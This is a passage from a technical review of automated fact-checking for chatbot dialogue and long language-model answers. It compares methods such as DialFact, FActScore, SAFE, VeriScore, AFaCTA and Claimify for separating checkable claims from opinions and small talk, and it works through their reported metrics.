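3. An inference model, a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, removed rewrites that did not follow from the original or that contradicted it. This left 6.3%, or about 29 candidates per claim.
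4. The last kept up to three candidates that a classifier found hardest to tell apart from real wizards' replies.

For the supported and refuted claims in the test set, annotators then picked the best rewrite by hand. People who judged a sample of the filtered rewrites against the evidence scored 0.82 for reaching the original verdict, compared with 0.96 for FEVER's own claims. Some of the fall in performance may therefore come from altered meaning rather than chatty style, although the hand-picking should have reduced this problem in the test set.

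The fall was largest in the search for evidence. WikiAPI, a popular search method, matches words in the claim to Wikipedia articles. It usually found the articles with the evidence for the original claims (90.0% document recall), but its recall fell to 72.2% on the chatty versions. The articles it retrieved most often included "It", "I", "You" and "Yes (band)", the last because many rewrites contained the word "yes". Another word-matching method often returned "Yea (football club)".

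A third search method, Dense Passage Retrieval, compares passages by meaning instead of matching words. Its recall fell only from 84.0% to 79.6%, and no filler words appeared among its ten most frequent results. Improving the search would not have solved the whole problem, because even when Kim and colleagues supplied the right evidence, the accuracy of their better verdict model fell from 77.5% to 67.7%.

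A simple fix is to give the search software a list of words to ignore. Gupta and colleagues later did this with WikiAPI and report much better search results. Such a list filters out "yes" and "yeah", but it doesn't help with "I love the west of Ireland", which names a real place with a long Wikipedia article.

Every rewrite in this collection was made from a FEVER claim, so each contains something to check. Some also contain personal remarks that BART added. "Firefox is a desktop browser" became a statement that the speaker uses Firefox as a desktop browser, but the verdict still depends only on whether Firefox is one. A triage step that marked every rewrite as checkable would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows how much uncheckable wording can harm fact-checking, but not whether a program would recognise a reply with nothing to check.

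### How many replies have nothing to check

To test that, researchers needed replies without any checkable claim, and chatbots produced plenty of them. In *Rome was built in 1776*, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 3,600 replies in the wizards' conversations. Before seeing any evidence, annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it suited the conversation and on how much it needed verifying. Of the 2,781 replies that suited the conversation, 912 (33%) scored too low on the need for verification to go any further. For a second set of 1,000 replies, Santhanam and colleagues report 41.6%, though that figure may include some replies that failed because they didn't suit the conversation.

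The uncheckable replies included opinions, suggestions, changes of topic, yes-or-no questions and personal information such as "I live in the Arctic region." "I think Federer is the best" needed no check, but "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" did, because it implies that Nadal belongs to a particular group of four tennis players. Like the Supreme Court in *Milkovich*, the annotators treated implied facts as claims to check.

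Replies that mixed facts with feelings caused trouble at the next step, when they were checked against evidence. In one, the speaker loves pecan pie and adds that people often serve it with whipped cream. The evidence confirmed how people serve the pie, but four ready-made inference models labeled the reply "not enough information", apparently because the evidence did not cover the speaker's love of pie. The detector that Santhanam and colleagues built got this reply right, but that is weak evidence of its skill because it accepted nearly every reply. It caught about four of the 82 replies in one set that conflicted with the evidence or went beyond it.

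In these first attempts, people did the sorting and recorded only how much checking each reply needed. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) later used software to sort uncheckable statements in dialogue by why they can't be checked.

### The DialFact replies

Gupta and colleagues built DialFact, a dataset for testing whether software can do this sorting. It contains 22,245 replies, each continuing a conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia. A program must decide whether each reply is checkable, find evidence in Wikipedia and give a verdict.

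Gupta and colleagues call a reply "verifiable" if it contains at least one factual claim that could be checked against Wikipedia, and "non-verifiable" if it contains none, for instance because it consists entirely of personal opinions or personal information. Annotators marked non-verifiable replies as "Fully Personal or Generic", an option that also covered small talk.

In the earlier conversation with someone who has family in Ireland, the answer "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable, which is a separate matter from whether it is false when software says it. In three other answers to "Have you ever been there?", the speaker also says they have never been, but adds a claim that makes the answer verifiable. One is the answer about Europe's most popular tourist location. Another places Ireland in the north Atlantic, which the evidence supports, and the third places it in the north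 Pacific, which the evidence refutes.

A reply needs only one checkable claim to get the label, so the whole answer goes on to the next step, even though nobody can look up whether the speaker has been to Ireland. The software can tell from the label that a reply contains a claim, but not where the claim is.

Under this definition, a reply can be verifiable even if Wikipedia doesn't settle it. One example in the instructions is "Jazz is now played in all parts of the world except Russia." But if a speaker says they have mostly used hunting for pest control, that is a personal detail and not verifiable, even though an encyclopedia would confirm that people hunt pests.

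About half the replies are machine-made. Gupta and colleagues changed real wizards' replies, for example by adding "not", replacing a name with a similar one, or blanking out words and having a language model fill the gaps. They also trained the chatbot Blenderbot to write replies from Wikipedia sentences, then gave it irrelevant sentences or none at all. For each conversation they kept the four replies that were hardest for existing models to classify. People wrote the other half. They saw a conversation and some evidence, and had to write a factual reply that matched a given verdict.

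Since the instructions asked people for factual replies, they wrote hardly any uncheckable ones. The table shows the counts for the test set.

| Source of reply | Checkable | Uncheckable | Share uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 4,919 | 1,305 | 21% |
| Written by people | 5,501 | 84 | 1.5% |
| All | 10,420 | 1,389 | 12% |

This is a weakness in the test, because a program that detected signs of machine writing would do better than chance at finding uncheckable replies without assessing whether evidence could settle them. The 12% share also reflects how Gupta and colleagues assembled the collection, not how people or chatbots talk. In the replies that Santhanam and colleagues collected, the share was nearly three times as high.

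### How the annotators labelled the replies

Eighty-seven workers who had passed a qualification test did most of the labelling. They saw the conversation, the reply and some possibly relevant Wikipedia sentences. They decided whether the reply contained a fact, picked out the relevant evidence and chose a verdict. If they marked a reply as fully personal or generic, the form filled in "not enough information" as the verdict. Each machine-generated reply was labelled three times, and Gupta and colleagues kept the majority label. They also had the human-written replies relabelled, and dropped about 7% because the new verdicts did not match the one the writer intended.

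To measure agreement, Gupta and colleagues collected two extra sets of labels for 1,200 replies. Krippendorff's alpha for the verdict was 0.68 on replies written by people and 0.58 on machine-generated ones. It was only 0.49 for whether a reply was checkable at all. Claims such as the one about Guns N' Roses as the greatest rock band were hard to classify as checkable or not, but workers who disagreed about them would still usually choose "not enough information" as the verdict, which helps explain the higher agreement on verdicts.

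An alpha of 0.49 can occur with high raw agreement when one label is rare. If 12% of the 1,200 replies were uncheckable, as in the test set, two labels drawn at random would differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). With an alpha of 0.49, two workers would disagree about 51% as often as that, or on about 11% of the replies. They would agree on the other 89%, but there would be almost as many disagreements as uncheckable replies.

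Raw agreement for English is higher in a more recent collection, but the figures are hard to compare. For *TRILOGUE*, Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026) used language models to write nearly 12,000 podcast-style dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh, and to label each turn as check-worthy or not before giving any verdict. Human annotators agreed with the check-worthiness labels on 95.8% of the English turns they examined and 85.5% of the Russian ones. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The annotators also saw any evidence attached to a turn, and only turns already labelled check-worthy had evidence, so they could sometimes have guessed the label.

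### Three simple ways to sort

Gupta and colleagues tested three simple methods for telling checkable replies from uncheckable ones. Each method scores a reply and compares the score with a threshold chosen using a separate set of labelled replies.

The word-overlap method removes punctuation and common words such as "the" from a reply, then measures how much the remaining words overlap with each evidence sentence. The highest overlap is the reply's score. The idea is that someone who uses the same words as Wikipedia is probably stating a fact found there. The next table applies the method to the conversation about Ireland, with the evidence "Ireland is an island in the North Atlantic."

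| Part of the reply | Label | Words shared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I haven't been but want to! | Uncheckable | None |
| It is an island in the north Atlantic right? | Checkable, supported | island, north, Atlantic |
| Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific? | Checkable, refuted | north |
| I heard it's the most popular tourist location in Europe! | Checkable, not enough information | None |

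Neither the wish to visit Ireland nor the claim about tourism shares any words with the evidence, so no threshold can separate them. The false statement about the Pacific shares fewer words with the evidence than the true one about the Atlantic, so a strict threshold would drop the false one and keep the true one, although triage should treat them alike. An opinion such as "Ireland is my favourite island" would share two words and score higher than the false statement.

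The inference method uses a model trained on the dataset from *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). Welleck, Weston and colleagues built the dataset to help stop chatbots from contradicting themselves, for instance by claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor. Each example pairs a line of chat with a sentence describing a speaker, or pairs two such descriptions. Each pair is labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "how are you today?" is neutral towards "i drink espresso". Gupta and colleagues used the model's neutral score to judge whether a reply contained anything to check.

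But "neutral" only means that one sentence has no bearing on the other. Welleck and colleagues also label a sentence about owning an old car as neutral towards one about having pets, though both state facts about the speaker. An inference model should also label a factual claim neutral when the evidence does not settle it. The model therefore has the same difficulty as word overlap with the claim about Irish tourism.

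The third method adds the two scores. The first four rows of the table below show the results Gupta and colleagues report, in percent. The last row follows from the counts in the test set.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 on checkable replies | F1 on uncheckable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 64.2 | 19.2 |
| Word overlap | 79.4 | 88.1 | 33.8 |
| Dialogue inference | 82.1 | 89.9 | 37.1 |
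| Both together | 82.8 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Always answering "checkable" | 88.2 | 93.8 | 0 |

### What the accuracy figure hides

A program that always answers "checkable" correctly labels 10,420 of the 11,809 test replies, or 88.2%. It beats every method that Gupta and colleagues tried, both on accuracy and on F1 for checkable replies. An accuracy of 82.8% is therefore less impressive than it seems, because few of the test replies are uncheckable.

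The published figures also make it possible to estimate what the best method did. An accuracy of 82.8% means about 2,030 mistakes. For uncheckable replies, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + mistakes)

where "found" is the number of uncheckable replies that the method correctly identified, and "mistakes" includes errors in both directions. An F1 of 39.1% then gives about 650 found, out of 1,389. So the method caught 47% of the uncheckable replies. It also wrongly marked nearly 1,300 checkable replies as uncheckable, which means that only a third of its "uncheckable" labels were right. A fact-checker that relied on it would lose about one checkable reply in eight and would still look for evidence on more than half of the replies that had nothing to check.

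Accuracy also depends on the mix of replies. If a third of the replies were uncheckable, as Santhanam and colleagues found, and the best method made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would be about 74%, compared with 67% for always answering "checkable". The method would then score higher than always answering "checkable" instead of lower, without having improved. Recall and specificity don't have this problem, because each is calculated from only one kind of reply. The best method has a recall of about 88% and a specificity of 47%, while always answering "checkable" gives 100% and 0%.

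The same effect can inflate the score of a model that gives verdicts. In DialFact the right verdict for an uncheckable reply is always "not enough information", so a model can score well on these replies by giving that answer whenever the evidence and the reply have little in common. One model was trained on FEVER and VitaminC. VitaminC contains claims paired with nearly identical passages of evidence that lead to different verdicts. Given the right evidence, the model reached 57.6% accuracy on DialFact, but this fell to 52.7% when Gupta and colleagues removed the uncheckable replies. The accuracy of their own model barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.7%.

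Sorting whole replies doesn't help with replies that mix fact and opinion. In one DialFact reply, the speaker correctly says that the rock musician Dave Grohl was part of the group Them Crooked Vultures, and adds that "It was not one of his best groups." The annotators marked the reply as supported, but four of the six verdict models marked it as refuted, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the words "not one of". Even a perfect sorter would have passed on the whole reply, including the opinion, because it contains a factual claim.

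### Keeping the sentence closest to the evidence

Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, tried to remove opinions from a reply before the verdict model checked it. Retraining a FEVER model on conversations raised its score on DialFact but lowered its score on FEVER by 13 to 15 percentage points. They did not want to maintain a separate model for every kind of text, so they changed the verdict model's input instead of the model.

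The method works like this:

1. Search for evidence, using both the reply and the earlier conversation.
2. Split the reply into sentences.
3. Use a sentence encoder to turn each sentence of the reply, and each sentence of evidence, into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. Compare the vectors by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way.
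5. Keep the one sentence of the reply that is most similar to the evidence, and give only that sentence to the verdict model.

For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction counts.

In one example from Chamoun and colleagues, a reply about John Grisham opens with "I sure can!", describes him as an American writer, attorney and politician known for legal thrillers, and ends by calling his books awesome. The method keeps only the description, which the model correctly marks as supported. In another example, someone wrongly defines accounting as "the reading and listening of medical information" and adds that it seems like serious stuff. With the second remark removed, the model marks the definition as refuted.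 Every other model in the comparison, including those retrained on conversations, answers "not enough information".

The average gain was small. When this step was the only change, accuracy on DialFact rose from 57.84% to 59.72% for a model trained on FEVER and VitaminC, a net gain of about 220 replies out of 11,809, and from 50.75% to 53.30% for a model trained on FEVER alone. Better retrieval alone added about half a point to the stronger model, and the two changes together brought it to 60.72%. With the same improved retrieval, the best model retrained on conversations reached 63.63%, but it scored 64.88% on FEVER, compared with 76.99% for the model that wasn't retrained.

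These figures measure the accuracy of the final verdict. A higher figure suggests that the method often kept the right sentence, but a verdict can also be right by luck, or because the chatter would not have changed the model's verdict anyway.

The method fails on claims phrased as questions. In one DialFact conversation about gymnastics, the speaker asks whether the other person has tried "rhythmic gymnastics, trampolining and tumbling or any other FIG disciplines". The question implies that the three activities are disciplines of FIG, the sport's international federation. Wikipedia confirms this, and the annotators labelled the question as supported. The method had only one sentence to choose from, so it passed the question on unchanged. The verdict model, trained on plain statements, classified it as "not enough information", while models retrained on conversations classified it correctly.

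An alternative to cutting the reply is to rewrite it. Chamoun and colleagues tested software that turns casual sentences into formal ones, and verdict accuracy with the right evidence fell from 58.73% to 55.76%. In one case the software changed "thinnest" to "thin" in a claim about brown hair. According to the evidence, brown hair is thicker than fair hair but thinner than red, which refutes the original claim but not the new one. Replacing pronouns with names raised the search's document recall from 56.85% to 67.0% but did not improve the verdicts, because the software sometimes inserted the wrong name.

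More recent attempts at rewriting have made only modest progress. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) replace a pronoun only if the new sentence passes a check for consistency with the conversation. With the right evidence supplied, this raised macro F1 on DialFact from 61.1% to 62.9%, while having a language model do all the rewriting in one step lowered it to 56.9%. When the software had to find its own evidence, the consistency check brought a smaller gain, from 22.6% to 23.2%. Park and Zubiaga list filler words among the problems they leave unsolved.

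### Sorting after the search

Word overlap and the method of Chamoun and colleagues both compare a reply with evidence, so they can separate checkable claims from opinions and feelings only after the software has searched for that evidence. This doesn't reduce the number of searches, and filler words such as "yes" can still affect the search.

A bad search can then lead the method to select the wrong sentence. In another of Chamoun and colleagues' examples, a reply about Paul McCartney includes the words "Yes. I really like this band so I know." If a search treated "yes" as a name and returned the article on the band Yes, the sentence about liking a band might well be the closest to the evidence, and the method would keep that expression of feeling and discard the factual claim.

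Even with good evidence, the method always keeps exactly one sentence of a reply. If the reply contains only personal remarks, such as "I haven't been but want to!", one of them still goes to the verdict model. This doesn't lower the DialFact score as long as the model answers "not enough information", but a user would see a verdict on small talk.

Keeping only one sentence also fails when a reply makes several claims. In the earlier reply about a week in Ireland, the sentence calling Dublin the capital might match the evidence better than the one that puts the Cliffs of Moher in County Kerry. The software would then confirm that Dublin is the capital and never check where the cliffs are. If it chose the sentence about the cliffs instead, it would also keep the opinion that the view is breathtaking, because it selects whole sentences.

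Requiring a minimum similarity to the search results would let the method drop a reply altogether. But it could then drop the claim about Europe's most popular tourist location along with the wish to visit Ireland, if neither was similar enough.

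## Long answers from language models, 2023 to 2024

Replies in the early dialogue datasets were usually a sentence or two long. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people asked chatbots for explanations, travel plans and biographies, and the answers ran to many paragraphs. Keeping only the sentence closest to the evidence makes little sense when an answer contains thirty claims. But language models also let researchers sort claims without training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. Researchers could describe a checkable claim in a prompt, a set of written instructions, and have a model apply that description before anyone searched for evidence.

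The accuracy figures for the methods of 2023 and 2024 are out of date because much stronger models have replaced the ones they ran on. The methods' definitions and prompts are less dated. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still scores long answers with VeriScore, a 2024 method, but runs it on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.

### Scoring biographies fact by fact

Min and colleagues built FActScore in 2023 to measure how much of a long answer a trusted source supports. Whole sentences were too coarse to score, because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They split answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1815" would give three atomic facts, one each for her nationality, profession and year of birth.

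Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT (an earlier OpenAI model), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into separate claims, and annotators corrected the result. Other annotators then checked each claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average across its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. With the best settings for each system, the automatic scores were within two percentage points of the human ones.

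FActScore has no step for removing opinions. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies, which consist mostly of dates, jobs and film titles.

Even so, the annotators needed an "irrelevant" label for facts that did not belong in the biography. PerplexityAI produced many of these by copying search results that had little to do with the person. The published percentages show that irrelevant facts still counted against the score. Excluding them would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. Deciding which facts to count can therefore change a score by about 14 points, even for biographies.

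### What goes wrong with advice and conversation

Min and colleagues warn that FActScore does not suit nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts. Advice and conversation also contain sentences that state no fact, and a model that has to split everything into facts will extract supposed facts even from these.

Song and colleagues found many uncheckable claims when they tested SAFE, a 2024 method that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt. Examples included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". The method also extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". Splitting can also count one opinion more than once. From a sentence about Longwood House, the model extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports only the first two, the sentence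 scores 50%, although its one substantial fact is correct.

Some claims also lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate victory that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Such claims are common in explanations. In a sample of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the extracted claims averaged 12 words, compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies.

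### Removing claims after the split

In SAFE, Wei and colleagues added two steps after splitting a reply into claims. A language model rewrites each claim to replace vague references such as "he", then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. In their example, a chatbot asked about the Eiffel Tower adds that the Nile is in Egypt, which is easy to check but irrelevant to the question.

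SAFE's relevance filter is a poor way to select checkable claims. "Galway is a lovelier city than Dublin" is highly relevant to someone planning a week in Ireland, but no evidence can settle it. The filter can also remove claims that should be checked. Song and colleagues describe a question about beautifully decorated castles and an answer stating that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239. SAFE dropped that claim as irrelevant, although the writer had offered the castle as an example of a beautiful one.

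In a small test on five texts, SAFE removed 11% of 211 claims, or about 23. Song and colleagues judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. The others were tautologies or not claims at all, so the filter did remove some uncheckable material, but the extraction step should not have produced it. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that SAFE has no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so when there was nothing to extract, the model had no guidance on what to return.

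SAFE's evaluation provides little evidence on this problem. Wei and colleagues designed the method for 38 topics, but according to Song and colleagues, they compared it with human judgements only on FActScore's biographies. Biographies contain little opinion or advice, so they barely test triage. SAFE's verdicts did agree with human annotators well enough for Metropolitansky and Larson to reuse its verdict prompt.

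Factcheck-Bench, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023, also splits the text and then sorts the claims, but by kind instead of relevance. Its four labels are factual claim, opinion, "not a claim" (questions, exclamations and commands) and "other" (remarks such as "As a language model, I cannot..."). Under the guidelines for human annotators, a statement is checkable if public sources contain relevant documents, so personal experience is uncheckable even when it is objective. The guidelines also exclude obvious common sense, such as the sun rising in the east, and this exclusion is a judgement about importance. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues assume that chatbot users want to know whether every factual claim in an answer is true.

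Wang and colleagues' data could barely test the sorting because it contained so few opinions. They wanted answers that were full of facts and contained errors, and during annotation they removed seven questions about procedures and six non-factual ones. The remaining 94 answers gave 678 statements, of which 661 were factual claims, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim. ChatGPT sorted 93.2% of them correctly, but labelling every statement a factual claim would have scored 97.5%. ChatGPT also labelled more of the opinions as factual claims than as opinions.

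When ChatGPT only had to say whether a whole sentence contained a factual statement, its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 89.1% for always answering yes. It missed 46 of the 277 sentences that contained one. As with DialFact, accuracy is a poor guide because the classes are unequal in size. Wang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT does better on macro recall, the average of the recall for each class. For single claims, its macro recall was 0.53, compared with 0.33 for always choosing "factual claim". But macro recall gives the one "not a claim" statement as much weight as all 661 factual claims. With so few uncheckable claims, neither accuracy nor macro recall shows how well ChatGPT would sort an ordinary conversation.

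### Extracting only what can be checked

For VeriScore, Song and colleagues moved the separation of checkable claims from opinions into the extraction step. Given a single prompt, the model finds the checkable claims in a sentence, splits them and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It leaves out opinions, so no later step has to remove them.

The definition of a verifiable claim comes from linguistics. Such a claim describes a single event, such as the founding of a company, or a single state, such as a town's location, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The prompt adds that each fact should be verifiable against reliable outside sources. It excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. If nothing remains, the model must write "No verifiable claim."

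The model processes an answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes the user's question, up to three sentences before the marked one and one sentence after it, so that it can replace pronouns with names. Worked examples in the prompt show what to keep. In one, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and then speculates about how basketball history might have gone differently. The sample answer keeps only the fact that Garnett said those words. Another example, about a quarrel over wedding cake samples, yields no claims. The distinction between fact and opinion is not always sharp, since a third example lists "Sweet potatoes' roots are sweet-tasting" as a fact.

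Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's claim extraction on 120 texts of eight kinds. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and chose the list with more checkable and less uncheckable content. They preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, or 93%. This is good evidence that the instructions kept out opinions and personal stories, but the comparison favoured VeriScore because, to save time and money, the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance filter, which would have removed some of the uncheckable claims.

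The number of claims per sentence also varied sensibly with the kind of text:

| Kind of text written by GPT-4 | Checkable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.03 |
| Answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations | 1.71 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

VeriScore extracted about one claim per story from the fiction, whereas a method that extracted everything would have found many "facts" there. Song and colleagues examined the few claims it extracted from two models' stories and judged that evidence could settle 83% of those from one model and 71% of those from the other.

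A statement can describe an event and still be too vague to check. "Martha had passed away" fits the definition's basic form, but it doesn't give enough detail to search for the right Martha. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that VeriScore had classed as verifiable but that search results had left undecided, and tried to settle them by hand. Two were too vague, and reading a full web page confirmed one. Further searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one of them.

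The final score, F1@K, depends on the number of supported claims as well as their share, so a chatbot cannot get a perfect score by making one safe statement. The score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, P and R. P is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. R is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers for that kind of task. The earlier ten-sentence reply had six claims, five of them supported. If K were 10, P would be 0.83, R would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.63.

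This works less well for conversation, where a short reply is often best. On a set of questions that mostly need short answers, GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku, 74.7% against 72.7%. It still scored lower because, with K set at 4, its answers averaged 3.4 claims and Haiku's averaged 5.5.

### Opinions that contain facts

VeriScore's prompt lists subjective statements among the things to exclude, but gives little guidance on opinions based on facts. Ni and colleagues made such sentences central to AFaCTA, a 2024 method for labelling political speeches. They define a fact as a statement that evidence can objectively show to be true or false, and an opinion as a judgement based on facts. They count a statement as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also expresses an opinion.

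One example in the AFaCTA paper comes from a governor's speech after storms in Alaska, "We are so thankful that we haven't suffered any loss of life". The governor adds that it is heartening to hear of Alaskans helping each other. A classifier that looks for emotional language would probably discard the sentence. GPT-4, following one of AFaCTA's prompts, separated the gratitude from the factual part, "There hasn't been any loss of life due to the storms." Its output added that official records and reports from hospitals and emergency services could confirm this. The governor's thankfulness can't be checked, but the sentence is a factual claim because it states that nobody died.

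The word "explicitly" keeps the definition from covering almost everything. "The pizza is delicious" assumes that pizza is food, but the speaker isn't claiming that. Ni and colleagues count a fact only if it follows directly from the sentence. When the same governor thanks his wife of 34 years by name, her name and the length of their marriage both count as facts.

A fact must also be specific enough to guide a search. "Birmingham is small" gives no standard of comparison, so Ni and colleagues treat it as an opinion. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is more specific, but it could refer to area or population. If the speaker specifies population, a fact-checker knows which figures to look up. The human annotators could answer "maybe" for borderline cases, but then had to decide whether the sentence leaned towards fact or opinion.

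The rule about explicit facts is hard to apply consistently. In another speech, a governor says he is glad to be back at the capitol addressing the legislature in person. GPT-4 counted this as a factual claim, which Ni and colleagues list as an error because the sentence does not state the fact explicitly. Yet his words imply that he is back at the capitol, just as the Alaskan governor's words imply that nobody died. The difference seems to be one of importance, since nobody in the room would need to check where the governor was.

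Ni and colleagues argue that a claim's importance should not affect whether it counts as checkable. In their view, checkability depends on the text of the sentence, and perhaps a little surrounding text to explain it, while check-worthiness depends on social context, such as who is speaking and how controversial the topic is. They describe Donald Trump's taste for well-done steak with ketchup as an unverifiable preference that still became check-worthy because his critics used it against him.

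The argument is mostly right, though judging checkability also takes some knowledge of the world. Public records may show how long a governor has been married, but a fact-checker has nothing to look up when a stranger in a chat makes the same claim. Ni and colleagues used such knowledge when they classed a remark about hard years for medical staff as verifiable. They reasoned that COVID was a public event with data on workloads and stress.

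AFaCTA also treats personal experience differently from Factcheck-Bench and VeriScore. Under one of its prompts, anything specific that a person did counts as a fact, even if that person is the speaker. "I woke up at 7am today" would therefore probably count as a factual claim, although Full Fact, Factcheck-Bench and VeriScore would all leave it out. The broader rule may make sense for a politician with a public diary, but applying it to an ordinary chat would send many private details to a search engine.

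### Putting several prompts to a vote

AFaCTA asks a language model about the same sentence in several ways, showing it the sentences before and after as context:

1. A direct prompt asks whether the sentence contains any objective information. The model may answer only yes or no, which counts as one vote.
2. An extraction prompt has the model separate objective from subjective information, write out the factual part and explain whether anyone could verify it. The model also has to match the fact to a list adapted from Full Fact's categories. This gives another vote.
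3. In a debate, the model argues that the sentence contains objective information, then argues that it doesn't. A further prompt asks which argument is better. Models tend to favour an argument because of its position, so AFaCTA asks twice with the order reversed. Each answer counts as half a vote.

A sentence that gets more than 1.5 of the three votes counts as a factual claim. If all the votes agree, Ni and colleagues accept the label automatically. They recommend that a person review the rest.

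The test used 816 sentences from four speeches that US governors gave in 2022. Two experts, PhD students familiar with political speech and claim detection, labelled every sentence independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The table compares GPT-4 with the experts. Accuracy is measured against the labels the experts agreed on, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

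| | Votes unanimous (49% of sentences) | Votes split (51%) | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 98.5% | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Experts' average accuracy | 94.9% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| Kappa, GPT-4 with the experts | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Kappa, between the two experts | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

When the votes were unanimous, GPT-4 made six errors on about 400 sentences and agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. On the other half, where the votes were split, it did much worse than the experts. The method could therefore save about half of the experts' labelling work but could not replace their judgement on difficult sentences. The experts' accuracy scores are not fully independent, because each expert's first answers were compared with labels that the two later chose together.

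Voting barely improved the labels. The direct yes-or-no prompt alone reached 85.5% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the full vote, while the other two steps used about 15 times as much text. The vote did help identify which labels to trust. Ni and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the direct question 11 times and kept the sentences on which all 11 answers agreed. Accuracy on those was only 84.2%, so asking different questions was a much better test of confidence than repeating one.

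The method also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 was right 90.4% of the time on its unanimous labels, and nearly all its errors were missed factual claims, often because it required more detail. Two small open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, were unusable as debate judges because they changed their answer in at least 97% of cases when the order of the arguments changed.

### One mixed sentence and one piece of advice

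The earlier reply about a week in Ireland included the sentence "The Cliffs of Moher are in County Kerry, and the view from the top is breathtaking." It also told the user to pack a good raincoat. The table shows what each method should do with these sentences if the model follows its instructions.

| Method | Cliffs in Kerry, breathtaking view | Pack a good raincoat |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Splits off the location and the view, and probably keeps both as relevant | May turn the advice into a claim and keep it as relevant |
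| Factcheck-Bench | Labels the location a factual claim and the view an opinion | Labels it "not a claim" |
| VeriScore | Extracts only the location | Returns "No verifiable claim" |
| AFaCTA | Labels the whole sentence a factual claim | Probably finds no factual claim |

All four would correctly send the error about County Kerry to the search. SAFE would probably check the opinion as well. Factcheck-Bench handles the sentence correctly if the model splits it in the right place and recognises the opinion, which ChatGPT often failed to do. AFaCTA passes on the opinion along with the location. Its extraction prompt writes out the factual part, but the vote only labels the whole sentence, so another step would have to remove the opinion.

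Advice is harder to classify when it comes with a reason. "Pack a good raincoat, because it rains on most days in Galway" contains a claim that weather records can confirm or refute. AFaCTA's definition clearly includes that claim. VeriScore's prompt contains instructions to extract every verifiable fact in a sentence but also to leave out advice, so a model might extract the claim about rain or discard the whole sentence.

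A sentence on its own does not always show whether it is advice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item, "Investing in renewable energy sources," which could be a recommendation to businesses or a description of what one company has done. The line that introduces the list would normally make this clear, but in a long list it may fall outside the few sentences given to the model.

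## Keeping the factual part of a mixed sentence, 2025 to 2026

AFaCTA passes mixed sentences along whole, and VeriScore misses many sentences that contain a claim. In 2025, Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research introduced Claimify, which has a separate step for mixed sentences. It cuts each one down to its checkable part before splitting that part into claims.

### The four stages of Claimify

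Claimify takes a user's question and the chatbot's answer, and works through the answer one sentence at a time:

1. Sentence splitting: software divides the answer into sentences and attaches context to each. In the published tests, the selection stage saw the five sentences before and the five after. The later stages saw only the five before.
2. Selection: a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It can answer that there is nothing, return a shortened version that keeps only the checkable part, or return the sentence unchanged because all of it is checkable.
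3. Disambiguation: the model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning. If the question and context settle the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make it plain. If they don't, Claimify discards the sentence.
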